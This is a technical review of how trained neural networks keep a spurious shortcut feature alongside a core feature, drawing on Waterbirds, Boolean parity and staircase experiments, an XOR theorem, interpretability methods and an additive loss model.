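# How a trained neural network can keep a shortcut and a core mechanism at the same time

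## What does it mean for one network to use a shortcut and a core feature at once?

A neural network that sorts images or texts into categories learns from labelled examples, but the labels do not specify which property of an example makes them correct. Often an easily detected property happens to accompany the right answer in the training data, while a property that is harder to detect determines it. A network can reduce its training error by using either, and many trained networks contain machinery for both. Finding out how the two fit together inside the network requires different methods from measuring how often its answers are right.

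Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a widely used image benchmark called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier has to label each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull, pelican or mallard, or a landbird, which is any other species in the collection. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

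The bird is the core feature, the cue that determines the label and stays valid when the data change. The background is the shortcut, or spurious feature. It correlates with the label in these pictures but doesn't determine it, since a pelican in a forest is still a pelican. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use "shortcut" for the whole decision rule rather than the cue, but they give a similar example, in which a network seems to classify cows well but fails when the cows are not on grass.

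The agreement rate λ is the share of training examples in which the shortcut points to the correct label. For Waterbirds, λ = 0.95. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) defines this formally. A core function f_c and a spurious function f_s each return +1 or −1, and the label is y = f_c. Each training example is drawn with probability λ from the inputs where f_c = f_s, and otherwise from the inputs where they differ. At λ = 0.5 the shortcut carries no information about the label, and at λ = 1 the two features agree on every training example, so the training data can't distinguish them.

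The majority groups contain the examples on which the features agree, here waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The minority groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Only about 240 of the 4,795 training pictures belong to a minority group, and 56 of those show a waterbird on land.

A program that looked only at the background would still get 95% right on new pictures drawn the same way. To expose reliance on the background, Sagawa and colleagues split the test birds evenly between the two kinds of scenery and reported worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. When they trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, normally, its average accuracy (weighting the groups as in the training data) was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. A network that judged by background alone would score zero on a minority group, and one that judged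 by the bird alone should score about as well there as on the other groups, so 60.0% fits neither. The network got all the training pictures right, including the 56, but these are so few that it may simply have memorised them.

### Three possible outcomes

A mechanism is the part of a network's computation that turns one cue into evidence for an answer. Suppose the bird classifier develops a mechanism for backgrounds early in training and one for birds later. What happens to the background mechanism?

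The shortcut may have been replaced, meaning that it has disappeared or lost all influence on the answer. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) examines a version of replacement called competing subnetworks. A subnetwork is a subset of a network's parts that still produces an answer when the rest are disabled. On this account, the network starts with several separate subnetworks, each a different solution to the task, and eventually converges on one. If the bird classifier converged on its bird detector, pelicans in forests should be no harder to classify than pelicans at sea. Disabling the bird detector should reduce the network to guessing, because it has no other working method, while disabling whatever remains of the water detector should change nothing.

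In parallel coexistence, both mechanisms contribute evidence to the final score. For a pelican in a forest, the bird's shape counts towards "waterbird" and the trees count against it, so the network answers correctly only if the shape counts for more. Disabling the water detector should help on such pictures but reduce confidence somewhat on ordinary ones. Disabling the bird detector should leave a pure background classifier, which would be right on nearly every majority example but wrong on nearly every minority one, far worse than guessing. Qiu and colleagues describe small networks of this kind, as does the more recent *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026).

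Layering means that the core mechanism is built from the shortcut's outputs. For example, one task that Bhaskar and colleagues use is judging whether a first sentence implies a second. A shortcut is to answer yes if the second sentence reuses the words of the first. This fails when "The doctor advised the president" is followed by "The president advised the doctor". But detecting repeated words is also useful to the proper solution, since a network can start to work out that the doctor and the president traded places by matching each with the earlier mention. Disabling the overlap detector would then also disable the check on who advised whom. Accuracy on minority examples would fall as a result, whereas under parallel coexistence it would rise.

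| | On minority examples | Disabling the shortcut's parts | Disabling the core feature's parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | As good as on majority examples | No change | Guessing on every group |
| Parallel coexistence | Right if the core evidence outweighs the shortcut; narrower margins | Minority examples improve; majority examples lose some margin | Majority examples right, minority examples wrong |
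| Layering | Right if the later parts correct the shortcut | Minority examples get worse | Majority examples right, minority examples wrong |

Disabling the shortcut's parts distinguishes all the outcomes, whereas disabling the core feature's parts cannot tell parallel coexistence from layering, since the shortcut alone survives in both. The shortcut test also matters in practice, because removing the shortcut is an obvious way to try to repair a biased model. The repair would work under parallel coexistence, do nothing under replacement and make the model worse under layering.

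A real network may not fit into just one row. Its two mechanisms may share some parts and not others. A network may also represent the background well but have a final layer that ignores that representation. This is replacement if we judge by the network's answers, though anyone who looked only at its internal representations would call it coexistence.

### Why accuracy does not settle it

Ordinary test data are of little use for finding out which features a network relies on. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In their training pictures, the stars always appear in two corners and the moons in the other two, and the moons are smaller. Separate rules based on shape, location and the number of white pixels all succeed on new pictures made the same way, so scores on those pictures can't distinguish the rules.

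Accuracy on minority examples, where the background suggests the wrong answer, can rule out a pure shortcut, which would get all of them wrong, but it can't rule out a shortcut used alongside the core feature. A network produces a raw score, or logit, for each answer, and the margin is how far these scores favour the correct one. Assume that the two kinds of evidence add. In one network, the bird contributes 3 points towards the right answer and the background contributes 1 point towards whichever answer it suggests, so the margin is 4 on majority examples and 2 on minority examples. In a second network, the bird contributes 3 points and the background nothing, so the margin is always 3. Both networks are 100% accurate on all groups, and their accuracy differs only when the bird evidence weakens. If a blurred bird contributes half a point, the first network has a margin of −0.5 on minority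 examples and gets them wrong, while the second has a margin of 0.5 and gets them right.

A model can fit its training data perfectly and still use a shortcut. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) gives a small linear regression in which the model fits every training point exactly and puts a weight of 1 on the spurious feature, because the solution that includes this feature has a smaller norm, meaning smaller weights overall, than the solution without it.

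Margins carry more information than accuracy, and a narrower margin on minority examples is a reason to suspect a surviving shortcut. It is not proof, because a network with no background mechanism might also have a narrower margin on a dark bird against trees, where the bird is harder to distinguish. Any measurement of outputs also has limits. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) constructs two systems, one with feedback loops and one without, that have identical output probabilities for every input at a chosen delay. No number of trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay can tell them apart, but recording one interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

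### Looking inside the network

Decoding, also called probing, tests whether a feature is present in a network's activations, the numbers its units produce for a given input. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes the trained network as f, its activations at layer l as f_l(x), and the probe as a classifier g that maps f_l(x) to some property z. For the bird classifier, one would freeze f, run pictures through it, and train g to predict the background from the activations. The pictures should be balanced between groups, because at λ = 0.95 a probe trained to predict the bird could score 95% by detecting the background instead. Even with balanced pictures, the probe's score needs a baseline, since probes can extract a good deal of information from networks with random weights.

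A network may not use a feature that a probe can decode from it. The probe g is trained after the network f and plays no part in f's predictions, so f's later layers may never use the information g finds. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) shows this with synthetic data, where probes recovered a property at well above chance even though it was pure noise for the task. However, Belinkov also cites a study in which the features that were easiest to extract tended to be the ones the model's predictions followed. A low probe score may mean that the feature is absent or that the probe is too simple to decode it.

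Ablation means disabling part of a trained network and observing what changes. The crudest method sets the part's output to zero. If the part never outputs zero in normal use, later layers can fail for reasons unrelated to the missing information. Bhaskar and colleagues instead substitute the part's average output over the training data, which removes whatever distinguishes one input from another but keeps the output at its usual level. A drop in accuracy is evidence that the behaviour depended on the part. The evidence is stronger if one compares the drop with the effect of ablating the same number of random parts, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. If accuracy doesn't drop, the result is harder to interpret, because another part may do the same job. Ablating a shortcut also requires first finding its parts, which may be spread across several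 layers. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that no single layer of its vision models was responsible for encoding the shortcut.

A variant of ablation removes a piece of information but leaves the part in place. If a linear probe has found a direction w in the activations that indicates the background, amnesic probing replaces each activation h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, which has no component along w. It then checks whether the answers change, which tests whether the decoded information has a causal effect on them. However, the erasure can leave copies of the information behind or damage other features.

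A pruning mask is a learned on/off choice for each part of a network whose weights stay fixed. Researchers use it to search for a set of parts that can produce a given behaviour, whereas in ablation they choose a part and measure the effect of disabling it. Bhaskar and colleagues give one mask entry to every attention head (a unit of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input) and every feed-forward layer. They let the entries vary between 0 and 1 and adjust them by gradient descent to keep the pruned network's predictions close to the full network's, with a penalty that pushes entries towards 0. They then round each entry to 0 or 1. One could run a similar search on the bird classifier, using only minority pictures, to see whether some subset of its parts classifies by the bird alone.

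Success would show that such a subset exists and suffices, but not that the full network works that way, because the search is itself a kind of training. Given enough switches, it can assemble a behaviour the original network never had, which is one reason Bhaskar and colleagues prune whole heads and layers rather than individual weights. Running the same search on a network with random weights helps check for this. There may also be more than one such subset. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares subnetworks found on different samples of input. The connections common to all of them recovered 71.4% of a full subnetwork's accuracy in one small language model but only 13.7% in a larger one.

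Activation patching copies an activation from a network's run on one input into its run on another. It suits Waterbirds because the same pelican can appear on either background. Researchers run the network on the pelican over water and store the activations, then run it on the pelican over forest and record the score for "waterbird". They then run the forest picture again, replacing the activation of one part of the network with the stored one. That part can be a whole layer, one attention head or a single neuron. Only the background differs between the pictures, so if the score rises, the part carries background information that later parts can use. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) applies the same method to film reviews. It swaps an actor's name that is associated with bad reviews for a neutral name of the same length, and measures the change in the difference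 between the two labels' logits.

Copying an activation tests different things depending on the direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes denoising from noising. Denoising puts an activation from a normal run into a corrupted one, which tests what is sufficient to restore a behaviour. Noising does the reverse and tests what is necessary to keep it. When two mechanisms work in parallel, the two tests can easily give different results. In a picture of a pelican at sea, the bird and the water each support the right answer, so either may be enough to restore it and neither may be necessary. An experimenter who noised one mechanism at a time, used only majority pictures and counted only right answers could conclude that neither mechanism did anything. Including minority pictures and measuring margins avoids this mistake.

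Patching may also put the network in a state that no real input would produce. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews a dispute about this. One group of researchers showed that patching a chosen direction in the activations can succeed by activating a parallel pathway that is normally dormant, and another group questioned how common this is in practice. A successful patch is therefore stronger evidence when other tests support it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks that patching restore the behaviour, ablation destroy it, and the effect carry over to examples not used in the search.

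## Do small networks learn the two features with separate neurons?

In a very small network, researchers can read from the weights which neurons use which feature, if the two features are separate in the training data. Qiu and colleagues built such data from strings of +1s and −1s. Their trained networks contained one group of neurons for the shortcut and another for the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar's *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* reports the same division in simulations and includes a proof about a more extreme case, in which the shortcut almost never fails.

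### Features made of bits

Each input in Qiu and colleagues' data is a string of bits, each +1 or −1. The shortcut depends on one block of bits, the core feature depends on another, and the remaining bits are noise. In the simplest version, both features are parities. A parity is the product of a set of bits, and its degree is the number of bits in that set.

Suppose the shortcut is the parity of two bits and the core feature is the parity of three. If the shortcut bits are (+1, −1) and the core bits are (−1, −1, −1), both features equal −1. The label matches the core feature, so it is also −1, and this is a majority example. Flipping any one core bit changes the label to +1 but leaves the shortcut at −1, which produces a minority example.

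Parities are hard to learn because knowing all but one of the bits is no better than guessing the product, and the time a network needs grows exponentially with the degree. Qiu and colleagues therefore also use an easier kind of function, the threshold staircase. It equals +1 if x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂…x_d is at least 0, and −1 otherwise. For the bits (+1, +1, −1), the three terms are +1, +1 and −1, so the staircase gives +1, whereas the parity is −1. Knowing only some of the bits does help with a staircase, and the first bit alone matches a three-bit staircase 75% of the time. A network can learn the short products first and use them to learn the longer ones, and the time it needs grows only polynomially with d. Qiu and colleagues consider staircases closer to real data, where training curves look similar.

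The main experiments pair a parity shortcut of degree 4 with a parity core feature of degree 10, or a staircase shortcut of degree 7 with a staircase core feature of degree 14. The agreement rate λ is 0.9. The network has a hidden layer of 100 neurons and an output layer that adds up their weighted outputs. Training uses fresh examples throughout, so the network can't memorise the minority examples as the Waterbirds classifier may have done.

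Qiu and colleagues track two correlations for each feature. The first is between the feature and the network's answers on balanced data, and it is 1 if they always match and 0 if they are unrelated. The second, the decoded correlation, is between the feature and the predictions of a linear probe, which they train on the hidden layer with at most 2,000 balanced examples and test on a separate set.

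### The shortcut's head start

In the parity task, the network learns the shortcut first because the gradient at the start of training is much larger for the bits of a low-degree parity than for those of a high-degree one. For degrees 4 and 10, the ratio between these gradients grows roughly as the cube of the input's length. At one stage, the network's answers match the shortcut completely and have no relation to the core feature.

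Learning the shortcut then slows down learning of the core feature. With cross-entropy loss, each example's effect on the weights is proportional to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. A network that has learned only the shortcut, and is as confident in it as the data justify, gives the shortcut's answer a probability of 0.9. The wrong label therefore gets a probability of 0.1 on majority examples, which are 90% of the data, and 0.9 on the remaining minority examples, for an average of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The average is 0.5 in a network that gives both labels equal probability, so the core feature starts to develop at 36% of its normal speed. In general, if λ is the fraction of majority examples, the relative speed is 4λ(1 − λ), which is about 4% at λ = 0.99.

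The experiments agree with this calculation, at least in direction. Agreement rates up to about 0.8 had little effect on how long the network took to learn the core feature, but above that the time rose steeply. Simpler shortcuts generally caused longer delays, and even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature caused some delay. The delay was temporary when fresh data kept coming, and at λ = 0.99 the network eventually fitted the core feature perfectly. On a limited dataset, the slower learning led to worse final performance.

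In the staircase task, the two features develop at the same time. This is a problem for repair methods that stop training early, treat the examples the early model gets wrong as the minority group, and give them more weight in a second round. Qiu and colleagues tried such methods on a harder staircase task with 60,000 examples and on a set of images with a hard shortcut. They measured how well the inferred minority group matched the real one by dividing the number of examples in both groups by the number in either. The best score stayed below 0.5, and retraining with the inferred groups did not improve worst-group accuracy.

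### How the neurons divide

Every hidden neuron has one weight for each input bit, so its weights show which feature it responds to. Late in training, Qiu and colleagues found some neurons with larger weights on the shortcut's bits and others with larger weights on the core feature's bits. Almost all the shortcut neurons continued to respond mainly to the shortcut. The core neurons' weights on the shortcut bits had not jumped early in training, when the network learned the shortcut. The core feature thus seems to develop in neurons that the network did not use for the shortcut, and Qiu and colleagues warn that a small network may have too few of these neurons to learn the core feature at all.

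Qiu and colleagues partly explain why shortcut neurons don't switch to the core feature later in the parity task. A neuron in these networks outputs zero unless the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. If its weights on the core bits are too small to affect whether it switches on, the gradient on each of those weights averages out to zero, because a single bit of a parity carries no information about the label. The neuron therefore doesn't shift to the core feature. The argument also assumes that the core neurons already respond with equal strength to every input. It doesn't apply to staircases, where a single bit is informative, so the finding that shortcut neurons also stay put in that task is only an observation. The evidence in both tasks consists of plots of individual neurons and of random batches, without a count of how many neurons mix the features.

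When a two-layer network learns the two features with separate neurons, the shortcut and the core mechanism coexist in parallel. The output is a weighted sum over the hidden neurons, so removing a shortcut neuron subtracts its term and leaves every other term unchanged. The design allowed little else, because layering requires later hidden neurons that build the core feature from the shortcut's outputs, and a network with one hidden layer has none.

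A deeper network has room for layering. Qiu and colleagues trained a four-layer network on staircases of degree 10 and 14, again at λ = 0.9, and sorted its neurons into core and shortcut neurons from the bottom layer upwards. Core neurons drew mainly on core neurons in the layer below, and shortcut neurons on shortcut neurons. This is better evidence against layering, but building one feature from the other would not have been useful on this data, because the shortcut's bits don't help compute the core feature. Detecting repeated words, by contrast, does help in working out who advised whom.

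### The same test on images

A photograph has no separate blocks of bits for the bird and the background, so Qiu and colleagues used an indirect test. They refitted the last layer of a trained ResNet-50 twice, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the shortcut. They then counted how many neurons had a weight above a threshold in each refit, and how many did in both. Besides Waterbirds, they used Domino images, which combine a picture of a truck or car with a handwritten 0 or 1 as the shortcut, and CelebA, which contains celebrity faces and in which hair colour and gender are correlated.

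| Dataset | Core neurons | Shortcut neurons | In both groups | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 5 |
| Domino | 86 | 81 | 5 | 3 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 10 |

The two features rely on mostly different neurons, but the counts give no sign that training separated them. Qiu and colleagues take the small overlaps as a sign that the network separates the features, yet all the overlaps are slightly larger than chance would produce (last column). A ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons feeding its last layer, and two groups of 135 and 72 picked at random from these would share about five. Most of the 1,622 neurons active in the Waterbirds model before the refit also fall outside both groups.

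Disabling the shared neurons did little damage. On Waterbirds, the correlation for the core feature fell from 0.834 to 0.779, and the correlation for the background fell from 0.826 to 0.816. The changes were even smaller on Domino, and on CelebA neither score fell by more than 0.04. So each feature remains available without the shared neurons, although six of them still noticeably affected bird recognition.

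Another possible explanation for the Waterbirds result is that the separate neurons came from earlier training. Networks that start from random weights fail to learn the core feature on this dataset, so the network with 135 core neurons must have started from weights already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. It could probably tell birds from backgrounds before it was trained on Waterbirds. If the separate neurons already existed by then, the result is weak evidence of how a network divides its neurons when it learns a shortcut and a core feature together.

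### Whether the shortcut neurons stay

When the agreement rate is high, the shortcut survives after the network has learned the core feature. Its decoded correlation and the total weight of the shortcut neurons, in both the hidden and output layers, stay high even after much longer training. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, did not remove it. Since these neurons keep their output weights, the shortcut still influences the answer as well as being decodable.

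At an agreement rate of about 0.6, the decoded correlation and the weights of the shortcut neurons both decline as the network learns the core feature. Qiu and colleagues call this an unusual form of forgetting, since the data haven't changed. They explain the contrast by calculating the shortcut weight that minimises the loss, given the agreement rate and the network's confidence in the core feature.

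The learning rate, which sets the step size of each weight update, matters as well as the agreement rate. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the same type of parity data, with an agreement rate of 0.9, and on several image datasets. Larger learning rates made the networks more accurate on balanced test data and more reliant on the core feature. Qiu and colleagues used a small learning rate of 0.0001 in their Boolean experiments, so their shortcut neurons may be more persistent than those of a network trained with a larger one.

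The division also offers a simple explanation of last-layer retraining, which keeps a trained network's features and refits only the final layer. If the features occupy separate neurons, the new layer can remove the shortcut's influence by giving its neurons less weight. Qiu and colleagues measured the mean output weight of each group of neurons before and after refitting.

| | Parity: core | Parity: shortcut | Staircase: core | Staircase: shortcut |
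|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before refitting | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| Refitted on the original data | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Refitted on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

In the parity network, core neurons had 1.6 times the weight of shortcut neurons before the refit and 57 times the weight after a refit on balanced data. The 57 is rough because the shortcut neurons' weight was rounded to 0.01 before dividing, but that weight clearly fell almost to zero. The ratio also rose, to 3.6, after a refit on the original data with the shortcut intact.

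For real datasets, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, attribute the method's success mainly to better group balance in the data used for the refit. Their account of which data cause the change is compatible with the other account, of which weights change. However, better balance can't fully explain the change in the small networks, because the ratio rose even without it.

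A successful refit is weak evidence that the features have separate neurons. A linear layer can also remove a shortcut from neurons that mix both features, by combining them so that the shortcut's contributions cancel. A refit also cannot supply a core feature that the network never learned properly. On the harder staircase task, a balanced refit raised the core correlation only from 0.56 to 0.62, while a network trained on balanced data from the start reached 0.76.

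### What the XOR theorem proves

Qiu and colleagues prove that a network trained one layer at a time learns the shortcut first. Their results about the later stages assume that the network's neurons are already divided between the two features, so their analysis doesn't cover ordinary training from start to finish. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse a two-layer network whose layers are trained together by ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch of examples.

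LaBonte and Muthukumar use simpler features. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two bits of each input, +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. The third bit is the shortcut and equals the label with probability λ. (They use λ for the opposite share, so I have converted the values here.) All other bits are noise. XOR is a parity of degree 2 with its sign reversed, and a single bit is a parity of degree 1, so this is close to the simplest case of Qiu and colleagues' parity task. One neuron can detect the shortcut's value, while the smallest network that computes XOR in the ideal way needs four neurons, two that respond when the bits differ and two that respond when they match.

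Another researcher had already proved that such a network can learn XOR, without a shortcut, from only slightly more examples than the input length d (d times a power of log d). LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that this amount of data is not enough when a nearly perfect shortcut is present. Their theorem applies when the minority share, 1 − λ, shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows. By the time the network would have learned XOR without the shortcut, its accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on majority examples and at most d^(−C) on minority examples, for some large constant C. These accuracies approach 1 and 0 as d grows.

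The proof follows the weights through several phases. Each neuron has a weight on the shortcut bit and an output weight, and their signs may disagree at the start. In a very short first phase, the signs come to agree, so that every active neuron moves the answer towards the shortcut's value. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The weights for XOR can grow at a similar rate, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d.

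By the third phase, which takes up most of training, the shortcut is so strong that typical majority examples have a large positive margin and typical minority examples have a negative margin of about the same size. The network now classifies the majority examples correctly with high confidence, so they hardly affect the weights. Each minority example would still affect the weights strongly, but there are too few of them to matter. XOR grows exponentially more slowly as the margins increase.

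The theorem covers a fixed length of training, so it doesn't rule out the network learning XOR later. It also describes a network in which the shortcut dominates every neuron and no group of core neurons forms, so the two mechanisms don't coexist. The condition on the minority share applies as d grows without limit, so it sets no exact threshold for a network of a given size.

### Simulations with a weaker shortcut

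LaBonte and Muthukumar use simulations to study what happens when the agreement rate stays fixed below 1, and they call the evidence preliminary. Their equations give a reason to expect a different outcome. The shortcut stops growing once the network's confidence in it matches the agreement rate. If the confidence exceeds that rate, the shortcut starts to shrink, which may let XOR grow.

One experiment used a network of 10 neurons, with inputs of 100 bits and 5,000 examples in each batch. When the minority share was large enough, the shortcut weights rose and then fell, and around step 500 several neurons learned XOR. The neurons with large XOR weights were exactly those with small shortcut weights. More neurons learned XOR when the shortcut agreed with the label less often. In similar runs with 50 neurons, the network eventually classified both the majority and the minority group perfectly.

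The shortcut did not disappear completely in these simulations, even at the lower agreement rates. This is compatible with the fading that Qiu and colleagues saw at 0.6, since a feature can weaken substantially without reaching zero. LaBonte and Muthukumar also ran networks with 100 neurons and inputs of 1,000 bits.

They do prove one result for a fixed agreement rate, but only for an idealised model of a single neuron. It has one weight for the shortcut and one for XOR, and simplified equations describe how the two grow. Left alone, the shortcut weight settles at √γ, where γ = log(λ/(1 − λ)). If the XOR weight then starts from a small value w₀, it overtakes the shortcut weight after a time of

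log(√γ / w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ),

where time means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The formula ignores the effect of the growing XOR weight on the margins, which matters only shortly before the crossing.

For w₀ = 0.001, the crossing time is about 18 at an agreement rate of 0.9 and about 84 at 0.99, so the more reliable shortcut delays XOR longer. But at 0.6 the crossing time is about 33, even though XOR should overtake a less reliable shortcut sooner. This happens because the model makes a simplification, setting the neuron's output weight equal to its shortcut weight. XOR grows more slowly when the output weight is small, so a weak shortcut also slows XOR. In a real network, XOR can develop in neurons that carry little of the shortcut. The lemma makes it plausible that XOR catches up, but it models only one neuron, so it can't explain why the features end up in different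 neurons.

### An observation that later theory assumes

Neither group of researchers has proved that the neurons divide between the two features. Qiu and colleagues write that proving the two groups of neurons stay disjoint seems particularly difficult, and LaBonte and Muthukumar list both the division and the survival of the shortcut among their empirical findings. Both sets of experiments also favour a clean division, because the two features never share an input bit, so a neuron can ignore one feature's bits without losing any it needs for the other.

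Features in real data often overlap. Qiu and colleagues describe two text datasets, one on whether one sentence implies another and one on toxic comments, in which the shortcut and the core feature depend on the same words. Removing a negative word from a sentence removes a possible shortcut but can also change the sentence's meaning. A network trained on such data has to process the same words for both features and may well use the same neurons to do so.

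Some later theory nevertheless starts from the division. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) states its result about early training in terms of a spurious subnetwork that learns faster than a core subnetwork. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) make the split an explicit assumption, citing Qiu and colleagues for the idea. They treat training examples as players in a game, each of which strengthens either the core or the shortcut subnetwork. They sort all neurons into two disjoint groups and assume that the connections between the groups have a negligible effect in the long run. From this they derive that training on the whole dataset at once mainly strengthens the shortcut subnetwork, while training on small random batches mainly strengthens the core one. The derivation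 doesn't apply to a network in which core neurons depend on the shortcut neurons' outputs, because the effect of the connections between the groups would not be negligible.

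## How do the two mechanisms combine into one answer?

The simplest way for a network to use both features is to add the evidence from each. A two-layer network with separate neurons for each feature does this automatically. Qiu and colleagues use an additive model to calculate the shortcut's optimal strength, and in this model learning the core feature reduces that strength by at most half.

### The additive model

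The score is γ_c f_c + γ_s f_s, where f_c and f_s are the core and shortcut features, each +1 or −1, and γ_c and γ_s are the strengths of the corresponding mechanisms. A positive score gives the label +1. Each mechanism is assumed to respond with the same strength to every input.

The margin is therefore γ_c + γ_s on majority examples and γ_c − γ_s on minority examples. An example with margin m adds log(1 + e^(−m)) to the logistic loss, so the average loss is

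L = λ log(1 + e^(−(γ_c + γ_s))) + (1 − λ) log(1 + e^(−(γ_c − γ_s))).

A stronger shortcut reduces the first term and increases the second. To find the best γ_s for a given γ_c, we set the derivative with respect to γ_s to zero:

λ / (1 + e^(γ_c + γ_s)) = (1 − λ) / (1 + e^(γ_c − γ_s)).

The network gives the wrong label a probability of 1/(1 + e^m). At λ = 0.9 there are nine majority examples for every minority example, so the two sides balance when this probability is nine times as high on minority examples as on majority examples.

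Writing r for λ/(1 − λ) and u for e^(γ_s) turns the condition into a quadratic equation, e^(γ_c) u² − (r − 1)u − r e^(γ_c) = 0. Its positive solution gives

γ_s = log( [r − 1 + √((r − 1)² + 4r e^(2γ_c))] / (2e^(γ_c)) ).

For λ = 0.9, r is 9 and the results are as follows.

| Core strength γ_c | Best γ_s | Majority margin | Minority margin | Shortcut's share of majority margin | Speed of core learning |
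|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 | −2.20 | 100% | 36% |
| 1 | 1.57 | 2.57 | −0.57 | 61% | 48% |
| 2 | 1.28 | 3.28 | 0.72 | 39% | 55% |
| 5 | 1.11 | 6.11 | 3.89 | 18% | 60% |
| 15 | 1.10 | 16.10 | 13.90 | 7% | 60% |

In the first row, the network uses only the shortcut, and the best γ_s is log 9. Minority examples become correct once γ_c exceeds γ_s. When the two are equal, the margin on minority examples is zero, so the wrong label has probability 1/2 on those examples and must have probability 1/18 on majority examples. This gives e^(2γ_c) = 17, or γ_c = ½ log 17 ≈ 1.42. At λ = 0.99, the crossing point rises to γ_c ≈ 2.64.

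The last column gives the gradient on the core mechanism as a percentage of its value when the shortcut carries no information. It starts at 36%, the figure derived earlier for a network that has learned only the shortcut, and rises to a limit of 2√(λ(1 − λ)), which is 60%. So the shortcut still slows the growth of a well-learned core feature, but by less than it did at the start.

### Why half of the shortcut remains

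The shortcut's best strength falls as the core mechanism grows because the same γ_s then has a larger effect on the ratio of wrong-label probabilities. At γ_c = 0, the wrong label is e^(γ_s) times as probable on minority examples as on majority ones. When γ_c is large, both probabilities are small and each is close to e^(−m), so their ratio is e^(2γ_s). The ratio has to be 9 in both cases, so the best γ_s falls from log 9 ≈ 2.20 to ½ log 9 ≈ 1.10.

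Qiu and colleagues write that γ_s tends to 0 as γ_c grows without limit, but the best γ_s at finite values of γ_c does not. Rearranging the quadratic equation gives u² = r + (r − 1)u/e^(γ_c), where the last term is positive whenever λ is above 0.5. u² is then greater than r, and γ_s is greater than ½ log r. If γ_c were infinite, the loss would be zero for any finite γ_s, so γ_s = 0 would be no better than 1 or 2. The shortcut's share of the total score does tend to 0, because γ_c keeps growing and γ_s doesn't. Qiu and colleagues' practical conclusion that the shortcut keeps a positive weight still holds, and is even stronger. They base it on training always stopping at some finite γ_c, for which they suggest 15 as a likely upper limit.

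The best γ_s shows the same halving at every agreement rate, falling from 4.60 towards 2.30 at λ = 0.99 and from 0.41 towards 0.20 at λ = 0.6. The formula therefore explains why a less reliable shortcut is weaker, but it doesn't fully explain why the shortcut neurons faded at 0.6 and persisted at 0.9. At λ = 0.5 the best γ_s is 0 for every γ_c, which fits the near-zero shortcut weights that Qiu and colleagues found after refitting the last layer on balanced data.

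The idealised neuron of LaBonte and Muthukumar settles at the same balance. Its equilibrium of √(log(λ/(1 − λ))) is the value of a single weight. The shortcut's contribution to the score is the product of two such weights, one in each layer, so it equals log(λ/(1 − λ)).

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied how a linear classifier approaches this state. Their simplest dataset has one core number and one shortcut number per example, so it is the additive model in another form. In theory, endless training would make the classifier ignore the shortcut. But in their simulation, the shortcut's share of the weights seemed to stall, at a higher level when the agreement rate was higher. They prove that the ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the core's shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the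 training time, and that the constant is larger for more reliable shortcuts.

In the additive model, this decline is slow because the core strength grows roughly as log t while the shortcut's strength approaches ½ log(λ/(1 − λ)). For λ = 0.9, the ratio of shortcut to core strength after a million units of training time is about 1.10/13.8, or 8%, and halving it would take a trillion units.

Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the shortcut's early growth to the first updates, when all examples have about the same loss and the shortcut receives a push proportional to 2λ − 1. Later updates are much smaller. If the shortcut reaches 2.20 before the core strength reaches 5, the gradient that then shrinks the shortcut is about 80 times weaker than the one that first increased it. A real network may therefore keep a shortcut well above its best strength for a long time, although weight decay, a penalty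 on large weights, counteracts this.

To test the effect of the agreement rate in neural networks, researchers took images with equal numbers of majority and minority examples and duplicated the majority examples until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. This changed the proportions without adding new images to fit. Networks trained on the duplicated data were more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut, both on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs.

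### When some examples are harder than others

The shortcut's share vanishes in the additive model partly because the core mechanism gives every example the same margin. Real pictures vary in difficulty, and a larger set usually includes some hard ones, which take larger weights to fit. Nagarajan and colleagues show that this variation can preserve the shortcut's share however long training continues.

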